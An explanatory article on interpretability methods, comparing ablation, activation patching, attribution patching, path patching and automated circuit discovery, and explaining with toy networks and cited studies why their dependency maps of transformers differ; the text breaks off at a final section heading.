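# Combining ablation, activation patching and attribution to map dependencies in neural networks

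## What do ablation, patching and attribution do, and how can their maps differ?

Ablation, activation patching and attribution are methods for finding out which parts of a trained neural network a given behaviour depends on. Ablation removes a part and records how the output changes. Activation patching replaces the part's activity with its activity on a different input. Attribution estimates the effect of such a swap without performing it, using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change inside the network. All three belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can follow.

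The parts of a network are usually called components. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) applies the term to anything in a network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activity, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Researchers also treat learned features, which are directions in the network's activity that track some recognisable property, as components if they can intervene on them. A dependency exists when changing one component changes the output, or another component's activity or effect. A dependency map is a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the dependencies that some method has found. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a whole as extracting such causal graphs. The simplest map is a list of the components that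 the output depends on, and measuring edges between inner components takes extra work.

Different methods often produce different maps of the same network on the same task. Noise and approximation explain some of the disagreement. The methods also measure different things, so two correct maps can have nothing in common, even for a network of five components.

### The transformer and the measured output

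Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. In each of a series of layers, several attention heads gather information from the streams at the current and earlier positions and add the result to the current position's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that handles one position at a time, then takes the stream as input and adds a vector of its own. Because components add to the stream and do not overwrite it, an early head's contribution can reach the output both directly and through any later component that takes it as input. At the last position, a final step converts the stream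 into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, with a higher logit meaning a higher probability.

To say that a component matters, a researcher needs a measure of the model's output. The most common choice is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. In this task the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that does not repeat, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable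 as "John". The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because the sentence could also continue with words that are not names. Some components raise the scores of both names equally, for example by registering that a name should come next. Subtracting one score from the other cancels these effects and leaves the model's choice between the two names.

### From lesion studies to causal mediation

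The idea of learning what a part does by removing it comes from biology. Physiologists have long inferred a brain region's function from what an animal or patient can no longer do after that region is damaged. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the word "ablation" to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He did so because engineers may know exactly how they built each component without knowing how much it contributes to the whole.

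Mueller and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1980s pruned neural networks until they were small enough to read by hand. From about 2017, others forced individual neurons on or off in larger networks and observed the effect. The systematic version came when *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied causal mediation analysis, a technique from statistics, to language models. The technique splits the effect of a cause into the share that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the share that does not. In the paper's medical example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the outcome. The aspirin is the mediator here, and in a language model the mediator can be a neuron or an attention head between the input and the output.

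Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" moved these to 31.5% and 2.4%. To find out how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes on the man prompt. The resulting change in the output is the neuron's indirect effect, and the procedure is now called activation patching. They repeated it for other neurons and, by changing attention weights, for attention heads. On one set of sentences in GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. Results like this gave researchers reason to expect that a map of a behaviour could need only a few components.

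### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's activity with an uninformative value and lets the later layers recompute. The resulting drop in the logit difference is the component's effect. Zero ablation uses zeros as the replacement, while mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference inputs. Averaging removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they share. For example, if a head always signals that a name is due and also signals which name, its average can keep the information that a name is due but lose which name it is.

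*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists zero and mean ablation among the methods used in research projects, alongside activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from another input. The border between ablation and patching is partly a matter of convention. Some researchers describe zero and mean ablation as kinds of patching, while Cirillo and colleagues call patching from another input "interchange ablation". In practice, the replacement value matters more than the label, and Mueller and colleagues warn that it significantly affects which components are found to be influential.

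### Activation patching

Patching uses a clean run, in which the model processes the prompt of interest, and a corrupted run, in which it processes a contrasting prompt that has a different correct answer. For the IOI sentence, one contrasting prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the correct name. The researcher saves the activations from one run, then replaces one component's activation in the other run with its saved value and measures how much the output changes. A sweep repeats this for every component of interest.

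In activation patching, the choice of the two prompts determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations on this prompt encode that the text is in English, that it states a fact, and that it concerns a particular landmark. Ablating a component does damage if the component handles any of this information. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so it finds the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version would find those that track the language.

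A patch can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activity into the clean run to see what breaks, while denoising puts a clean activity into the corrupted run to see what it restores. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and they stress that neither result implies the other. In a 2026 preprint, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues give a proof that the two directions estimate distinct causal quantities. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for examining reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The library offers noising to measure necessity, denoising to measure sufficiency, and zero ablation to measure the effect of removal when there is no contrasting pair of inputs.

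In an example from outside language, Cirillo and colleagues trained a transformer to classify sounds from their spectrograms, then ran it on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and on one of rain. During the rain run, they replaced the first block's MLP activity with the activity saved from the vacuum cleaner run. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction flipped. Replacing the MLP activity of the second or third block alone also flipped it. If the vacuum cleaner recording is treated as the clean input, this is denoising. It shows that each of these three activities can carry enough information to change the answer, but not that the network would fail on the vacuum cleaner recording if one of them were missing.

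Papers use the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation inconsistently, sometimes for patching in general and sometimes for one direction of it. To compare two results, a reader has to check which prompt supplied the activations and which one received them.

### Attribution

Patching every component separately takes a separate run for each. This takes little computation for 144 heads but a lot for a large model with a great many neurons or features. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of patching each component. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt, then makes one backward pass through one of the two runs to compute gradients. The estimate for each component combines its gradient with the difference between its activities in the two runs. Cirillo and colleagues explain that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to cover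 all components.

Attribution patching assumes that the network responds linearly to changes in a component. It estimates the same effect that activation patching measures, with the same direction and prompts, and not the effect of removing the component. The linear assumption can introduce error. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a preprint whose experiments include the open model Llama-3.1-70B, uses attribution patching and zero ablation separately. It uses attribution patching to estimate the effect of putting a head's average clean activity into a corrupted run, one head at a time, and zero ablation to remove growing sets of heads from clean runs. The preprint bases its claims about how the selected heads affect behaviour on the zero ablations, not on the attribution scores alone.

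"Attribution" also commonly refers to methods that score input features, such as the pixels of an image. These scores indicate which parts of the input influence an answer, but not which components inside the network produce it.

### Probing a network and training a probe

Probing for dependencies means intervening on a network or differentiating through it. This differs from training a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a component's activities, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in those activities, but later components may not use it. Vig and colleagues point out that a representation may contain information by coincidence.

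The same reservation applies to other descriptive tools. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a preprint on how researchers assign roles to attention heads, treats even a strong, easily interpreted direction in the activations as descriptive until a separate intervention shows that the model uses it causally. So a probe can suggest where to intervene, but its results alone don't justify adding an edge to a dependency map.

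### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which fall into seven groups. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | Job in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
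|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where the first one stands |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, attending from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
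| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over from the name movers when a researcher removes those |

"S" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that contain three different names, none repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

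The figure covers only attention heads, because the MLPs stayed in place throughout. Preliminary tests suggested that no single MLP mattered much, apart from the first. But removing all the later MLPs at once left the model unable to do the task. A map made by ablating MLPs one at a time would not have shown this.

Later studies routinely use the IOI circuit as a benchmark for new methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to a ground truth in a realistic language model, because its discoverers found it by hand and ablated whole groups of heads, whereas later studies mostly rank heads automatically by their individual effects. However, the circuit only describes how one small model handles sentences from 15 templates.

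### A network of five components

In a real network nobody knows the true dependencies in advance, so when two maps differ it is hard to say whether one of them is wrong. An invented network avoids the problem. Let five components have activities A, B, C, D and E, and let the output be

Y = A·B + (C + D − C·D) + E.

In the clean run, all five activities equal 1. In the corrupted run, A, B, C and D equal 0, while E stays at 1, like a component that responds to something both prompts share. The product A·B is 1 only if both A and B are 1, and the bracketed term is 1 if at least one of C and D is 1. The clean output is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the corrupted output is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

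Noising A in the clean run sets it to 0, which makes the product 0 and lowers the output from 3 to 2. Noising C sets it to 0, but the bracket is still 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the output stays at 3. The pattern reverses in the corrupted run, where setting A to its clean value of 1 gives 1·0 = 0 and leaves the output unchanged, while setting C to 1 makes the bracket 1 and raises the output to 2. The table shows the output after each intervention on a single component.

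| Component | Noising (output starts at 3) | Denoising (output starts at 1) | Zero ablation of the clean run (output starts at 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Noising finds components A and B, denoising finds C and D, and zero ablation finds A, B and E, so no single method finds all five. The noising and denoising maps share no components, although both describe the same network on the same pair of inputs and neither contains a measurement error.

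Adding up the effects would not reveal that each method misses half of the components that change between the runs. The clean and corrupted outputs differ by 2. Noising finds effects of 1 for A and 1 for B, which sum to 2, and the effects that denoising finds for C and D also sum to 2. Either set therefore appears to account for the whole difference.

Attribution patching makes no error in this network, because the output is a straight-line function of any one component when the others are held fixed. It reproduces the noising map with gradients from the clean run and the denoising map with gradients from the corrupted run, so it does not resolve the disagreement between the maps either. In both cases it gives E a score of zero, because E's activity is the same in both runs.

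Trained networks show similar disagreements between methods, though with less tidy numbers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a preprint, reports the results of ablating and patching attention heads in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication task, the heads numbered 0 and 1 in each layer had their largest effects in layers 12 and 13 under both methods. For the heads numbered 2, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching in layer 6, so the choice of method would have changed where a researcher placed these heads' main contribution.

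## How is a dependency between two components measured?

The maps of the five-component network were lists, with no edges between components. An edge from component A to component B can stand for three different findings:

- A adds a signal to the residual stream, and B takes that signal directly as input.
- Changing A changes B's activity by any route, including routes through other components.
- B's importance for the output changes once a researcher removes A.

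One component's importance can depend on another even if no signal passes between them. In the five-component network, A and B feed separately into the product A·B, so A doesn't affect B's activity. But changing B from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1 when A is 1 and has no effect when A is 0.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose A affects the output Y both directly and through B, which copies A. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Starting from the clean run, a researcher can measure three effects. Setting A to 0 and letting B follow gives A's total effect. Setting A to 0 while holding B at 1 gives the direct effect. Leaving A at 1 and setting B to 0, its value when A is 0, gives the effect through B. The table shows the change in Y for three possible networks.

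| Output | Total effect of A | Direct effect of A | Effect of A through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A + B | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Y = B − A | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Y = A·B | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first network, the effects of the two routes add up to the total effect. In the second, they cancel, so patching A alone does not change the output, even though A has two working connections to it. In the third, blocking either route has the full effect, so the separate effects add up to twice the total.

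Activation patching lets everything after the patched component recompute, so it measures that component's total effect on the output. Papers use different names for this effect. Vig and colleagues call it an indirect effect, because the prompt's influence passes through the component. *HydraHead* (2026), a preprint on attention design, calls the same measurement a "direct effect", while *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) reserves that term for what path patching measures. Readers can tell which effect was measured more reliably from what the experimenters held fixed than from the name.

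### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find which heads in the IOI circuit feed into which others. An edge into a head can end at its query, its keys or its values. The head computes a query at the position it attends from, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there.

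To measure the edge from a sending head to, say, the query of a receiving head, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the second version and every other head's output frozen at its original value. The MLPs recompute.
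3. Save the query that the receiver would compute from this altered input.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the saved query, let everything after it recompute, and record the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so "direct" here means "not through another head". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that, in general, whether an effect counts as direct or mediated depends on which nodes and connections the researcher chooses. If the MLPs were also counted as nodes, some of the direct edges in the IOI circuit would become chains through MLPs.

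Wang and colleagues applied this test backwards from the output. They first patched direct paths to the output, which identified the name movers and negative name movers. Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified the S-inhibition heads, and patching paths into the values of those heads identified the duplicate token and induction heads. They always measured the effect at the output, not at the receiver, so if a sender changed a receiver a great deal but the change didn't affect the choice of name, they would record no edge.

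Later work also patches an attention head's inputs separately. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, uses one patch that replaces only the image keys that a head compares with its query, and another that replaces the values but leaves the attention weights unchanged. This distinguishes a change in where the head attends from a change in what it copies.

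Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Treating these as separate inputs lets a researcher change one path alone. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the researcher replaces only the first x with a different input and checks whether the result changes. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so in practice researchers test a hypothesis about a chosen set of paths.

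Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they help GPT-2 predict "athan". In the usual account, an earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position, the induction head's keys contain that information, and its query and values depend only on the tokens themselves. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and found that these paths explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the prediction error. Letting all the first-layer heads relay information about the same tokens raised this to 48.6%, which showed that the usual account had the right components but lacked many of the paths between them.

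### Removing edges one at a time

Choosing paths by hand is slow, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it cuts the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the signal on each edge with its value from the corrupted run. After each cut, it measures how much further the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays cut. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

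ACDC's cuts are permanent, so whether it keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already cut. In the five-component network, C and D can each compensate for the loss of the other. Cutting C's edge to the output first leaves the output at 3, so ACDC would discard that edge. Cutting D's edge would then lower the output to 2, so ACDC would keep it. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep C's edge and discard D's. The order did affect the result in one case in the ACDC experiments.

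ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. It failed to recover the negative name movers when its target was the logit difference, and it recovered them with the KL divergence only at very low thresholds, which also kept many more edges.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC needs at least one run for each edge it tests, and the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, for every edge at once. If y_j is the clean output of component j and ỹ_j its corrupted output, then component i receives

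Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ].

A mask z_ji of 1 passes the clean signal from j to i, and a mask of 0 passes the corrupted one. In an ordinary transformer, every later component reads from the same residual stream, so one cannot receive the clean signal while another receives the corrupted one. Edge Pruning therefore stores each component's output separately and assembles a different sum for each receiver. Training freezes the model's weights and adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while removing as many edges as possible. After training, a threshold rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

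On IOI sentences from many templates, this method produced circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 0.04% of the edges matched the full model on a logic task. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with worked examples, and 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one.

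A mask of 1 shows that an edge belongs to a set that works, but it does not measure the size of the edge's effect. If either C or D is enough, the pressure to remove edges favours keeping only one of them. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), rounding the masks does not guarantee that the surviving edges form a path from the start of the network to its output. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) deletes unreachable parts after training. It also trains the masks so that the rest of the network performs near chance once the circuit is removed. This requirement would favour including both C and D in the map, since a remainder that contained either one could still do part of the task.

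*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first screens edges with edge attribution patching, which takes less compute than training masks and uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge. It then trains masks on the remaining edges. The screening threshold is meant to keep components that score low but work together, such as the S-inhibition heads.

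### Attribution graphs

The edges in an attribution graph represent dependencies within a substitute for the model. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) builds this substitute by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Error nodes represent the difference between the real and imitated outputs at each point.

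*Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, explains that the method then also fixes the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activities. For a given prompt, both keep the values they had in the original model. Signals between features then pass only through linear operations, so the weight of an edge is the sending feature's activity times a constant. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from a fixed offset. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, which describes an open-source library for building such graphs, defines the edges as direct effects of each active feature, error node and input token on the other features and the output logits. These effects are exact for the substitute on that prompt, but the original model may behave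 differently. The library lets users test this by setting features to new values.

Fixing the attention patterns excludes some dependencies from an attribution graph. A head can still carry a signal from one feature to another through its values, but no edge can represent a feature's effect on where the head attends. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads have this kind of effect, making the name movers attend less to "John". The graph could show "Mary" reaching the output through the name movers, but not why they attended to "Mary". The graph also has no node for a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so it cannot show that another feature suppressed it.

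*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. But *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which applies attribution graphs to short factual prompts in the open model Gemma-2-2B, lists attention routing among the things it does not yet model. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025), which announced a public library for circuit tracing, describes the graphs as only "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

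### Edges at particular token positions

Attribution graphs keep token positions separate. Many automated methods instead add up an edge's scores at every position to give it a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways that adding up scores can hide edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and falls to the bottom of the ranking. Weak edges that act at many positions can also outrank a stronger edge that acts at only one. For example, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both.

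To measure the first problem, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once summing absolute scores. The top 1% of the two rankings differed in 17.1% of their edges. Using a single method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%, so sampling noise accounts for little of the gap. In a similar test of the second problem, the difference was 17.5% between methods and 3.6% between subsets.

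Haklay and colleagues instead score each edge separately at each position. They also add edges that cross positions, from a key or value at an earlier token to the output of a head at a later one. On a year-completion task, their position-aware circuits were as faithful as circuits that ignore positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each of its edges at every position. To combine scores across prompts of different lengths, they label spans by role, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

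### Heads or features as nodes

The result depends on the choice of component as well as the choice of position. When the nodes are heads, a single edge represents all the signals one head sends to another. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Patching in activations with the position signal inverted took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting the name signal took it to 1.77. Using features as nodes instead of heads could give each signal its own edge.

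In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) build graphs of this kind using sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activity as a sum of a few active features plus an error term. The features and error terms become the graph's nodes. The researchers estimate each node's effect on the output, keep the nodes above a threshold, and then do the same for the edges between those nodes.

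On subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 of these nodes explained most of the performance, while explaining half took around 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. These tests left out the first third of each circuit, where components respond to specific words. The comparison also favours features, because a single error term can contain much unexplained activity, and removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. The feature graphs are easier to interpret, but they depend on how well the autoencoders capture the network.

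### Dependencies that do not chain

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that dependencies in neural networks are generally not transitive, so a graph with arrows from A to B and from B to C doesn't establish that A affects C.

Measurements can show that B depends on A and C depends on B even when changing A does not change C. This can happen when the two measurements use different replacement values for B. For example, let A be either 0 or 1, let B = 1 + A, and let C be 1 if B is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. In the clean run A is 1, so B is 2 and C is 1. Changing A to 0 lowers B to 1, so B depends on A, but C stays at 1. Zero-ablating B changes C to 0, so C depends on B, but neither value of A makes B equal 0. If the researcher instead patched B with its value of 1 from the corrupted run, C would stay at 1, and the measurements would no longer show an edge from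 B to C or a chain from A to C.

Using consistent values doesn't remove the problem entirely. Mueller takes another case from the philosophy of causation, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder affects the hiker's survival both directly and through the ducking, and the two effects cancel, as in the network Y = B − A.

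Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantee that C depends on A when B depends on A and C depends on B: A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every route from A to C must pass through B. The numerical example breaks the first condition, and the hiker breaks the second. Mueller expects both conditions to be rarely met in neural networks, because many neurons influence each component and signals have many ways around it. The entire residual stream at one layer could serve as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret. Mueller bases this expectation on how networks are built, and does not measure how often such chains fail in trained models.

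One objection is that these examples treat effects as all or nothing, while effects in networks come in degrees. Mueller replies that the size of an effect need not carry along a chain either, and that researchers themselves treat effects as all or nothing when they keep only the edges above a threshold. He recommends treating each edge, by default, as describing only the two components it directly connects.

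A graph of local relationships can also show dependencies that a graph built around the model's output leaves out. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a feature for "the next item in a series" appears in layer 3 with no incoming edges. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activity as the target instead of the model's output. The new graph contained a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also contained features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data. Keeping every local dependency would make a graph too large to interpret, so Mueller suggests using more varied data to filter out those that matter for only a few inputs.

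## Why does the value put in a component's place change the map?

In the numerical example of a broken chain, C depended on B when B's value was replaced with zero, but not when it was replaced with the value from the corrupted run, even though the network was the same. The replacement value also changes a component's measured effect on the output, and in a simplified model of the residual stream, a short formula gives by how much.

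### The replacement-value formula

Suppose that a component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, with a strength α that varies from input to input. Suppose also that the readout, meaning the output of interest, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. Each unit of strength then moves the readout by a fixed amount β, and the component contributes βα in total. If a researcher replaces α with another value c and nothing else in the network changes, the readout moves by

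β(c − α).

The methods differ only in their choice of c. In the table, ᾱ is the average strength over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation takes the replacement from a randomly drawn input.

| Method | Replacement c | Change in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −βα |
| Mean ablation | ᾱ | β(ᾱ − α) |
| Resample ablation | α on a random input | β(α on the random input − α) |
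| Activation patching | α on the contrasting prompt | β(α on the contrasting prompt − α) |

Zero ablation measures a component's whole contribution on one input, while patching measures the difference between its contributions on two inputs. Patching therefore misses a component that contributes equally on both prompts, however large that contribution is, which is why component E of the five-component network appeared only under zero ablation. Zero ablation on the original prompt misses a component that is inactive there but active on the other prompt, which patching can detect.

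Mean ablation measures how far a component's contribution on one input departs from its average. The result differs from that of zero ablation by βᾱ on every input, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose components P and Q both have β = 1. P has a strength of 3 on every input, while Q has a strength of 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Zeroing P moves the readout by 3 and zeroing Q moves it by 1, so P looks more important. Mean ablation ranks Q higher, because replacing P's strength with its average of 3 changes nothing, while replacing Q's with its average of 0 still moves the readout by 1.

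Over many inputs, the average squared change is β²(σ² + ᾱ²) for zero ablation, β²σ² for mean ablation and 2β²σ² for resample ablation, where ᾱ is the mean of α and σ² is its variance. The component's mean therefore affects this measure only under zero ablation. Resampling doubles the variance term because the original value and the replacement both vary.

In this model, patching from one prompt to the other has an equally large effect in both directions, so any disagreement between noising and denoising must come from how components combine.

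### A patch that flips a decision and an ablation that does not

The preprint *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) introduces the distinction between level and contrast and constructs a case where the two lead to opposite conclusions. The network outputs option A when the readout is positive and option B when it is negative. In the smallest version, two components with β = 1 determine the readout. Each has a strength of 1 on the donor input, giving a readout of 2, and −0.5 on the receiving input, giving a readout of −1. The table shows what happens on the receiving input when a researcher replaces one component's strength.

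| Replacement for −0.5 | Change in the readout | New readout | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the donor's value (patching) | +1.5 | 0.5 | Flips to A |
| 0.25, the average over the pair (mean ablation) | +0.75 | −0.25 | Stays B |
| 0 (zero ablation) | +0.5 | −0.5 | Stays B |

Patching either component alone flips the choice, but ablating only one of them leaves the choice of B unchanged. Both results are correct, yet a researcher who ran only one experiment would draw a different map from a researcher who ran only the other. Khemais points out that the pattern resembles self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, although nothing in this network compensates.

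Patching can have a smaller effect than zero ablation. If a component had a strength of −2 on both inputs, zeroing it would move the readout by 2 and patching it would do nothing. Whether zero or mean ablation has the larger effect can also depend on the input. On the donor input of the example, zeroing one component lowers the readout by 1, while mean ablation lowers it by 0.75.

Khemais looked for the same disagreement in small transformers that he trained on a lookup task. Each input lists three pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and one more key, and the network has to output that key's value. In one format, the marker means that the key is correct as shown. In the other, it means that a fixed scrambling has turned the key into a different one, and the network has to reverse this first. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first layer's MLP between the two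 formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Removing the corresponding directions from the MLP's weights left 57% of answers correct on the receiving format. In nearly all the other cases, the network looked up the scrambled key as if it were the real one. The network therefore did need the component, but the dependency looked much weaker under ablation than under patching.

### Editing weights and patching activations

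Khemais's own analysis shows that, for a single component, editing the weights has the same effect as patching the activations, although he presents these results as a comparison between the two. A component with activity a and output weights W adds Wa to the residual stream. Let P be the matrix that picks out the direction to remove. A researcher can change the weights to W(I − P), where I is the identity matrix, or keep W and change the activity to (I − P)a at every token position. Both add W(I − P)a to the stream. The network computes a before it applies W, so editing W cannot alter a, and every later component receives the same input either way.

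In five trained networks, the weight route and the activation route never differed by more than 0.000008 logits, while typical readouts were between 3.9 and 8.5. When Khemais estimated P from different data for the activation route alone, the gap grew to as much as 6.6 logits. So if patching and ablation disagree about a single component, the cause is the replacement value or the choice of direction, not the fact that one experiment changes weights and the other changes activations.

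The equivalence allows everything after the component to recompute. The replacement-value formula makes the stronger assumption that nothing else changes, so it fails when a later component takes the removed contribution as input. For example, removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. In one of the networks, removing a single head made the model unscramble already correct keys on 93% of inputs. Removing both that head and its layer's MLP caused the opposite error, with the model taking scrambled keys literally on 98% of inputs. If the effects were additive, and each removal had fully erased the difference between the formats without favouring either one, both removals would have produced the same error.

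To measure this interaction, Khemais predicted the readout with the other components frozen and compared it with the edited network's readout. He did this for 39 configurations, which covered every subset of the important components in the five networks. The larger the interaction, the less often the frozen prediction gave the right answer. The Spearman correlation was −0.83, where −1 would mean that the two rankings run in exactly opposite orders.

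The first 14 configurations had also suggested a threshold: the prediction worked when the interaction was below about 7 logits and failed when it was above about 10, and no configurations fell in between. Khemais then tested this rule, without changing it, on new inputs for all 39 configurations. It failed for nine, including six of the 25 that hadn't been used to set it, and he withdrew the claim. The correlation held up at −0.85 on those 25, and at −0.90 on a second task with one smaller network. A large interaction is therefore a reason to distrust the formula, but no known cut-off separates the cases where it is reliable from those where it isn't. The evidence also comes from networks with only three or four layers.

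### An edge that exists only under zero ablation

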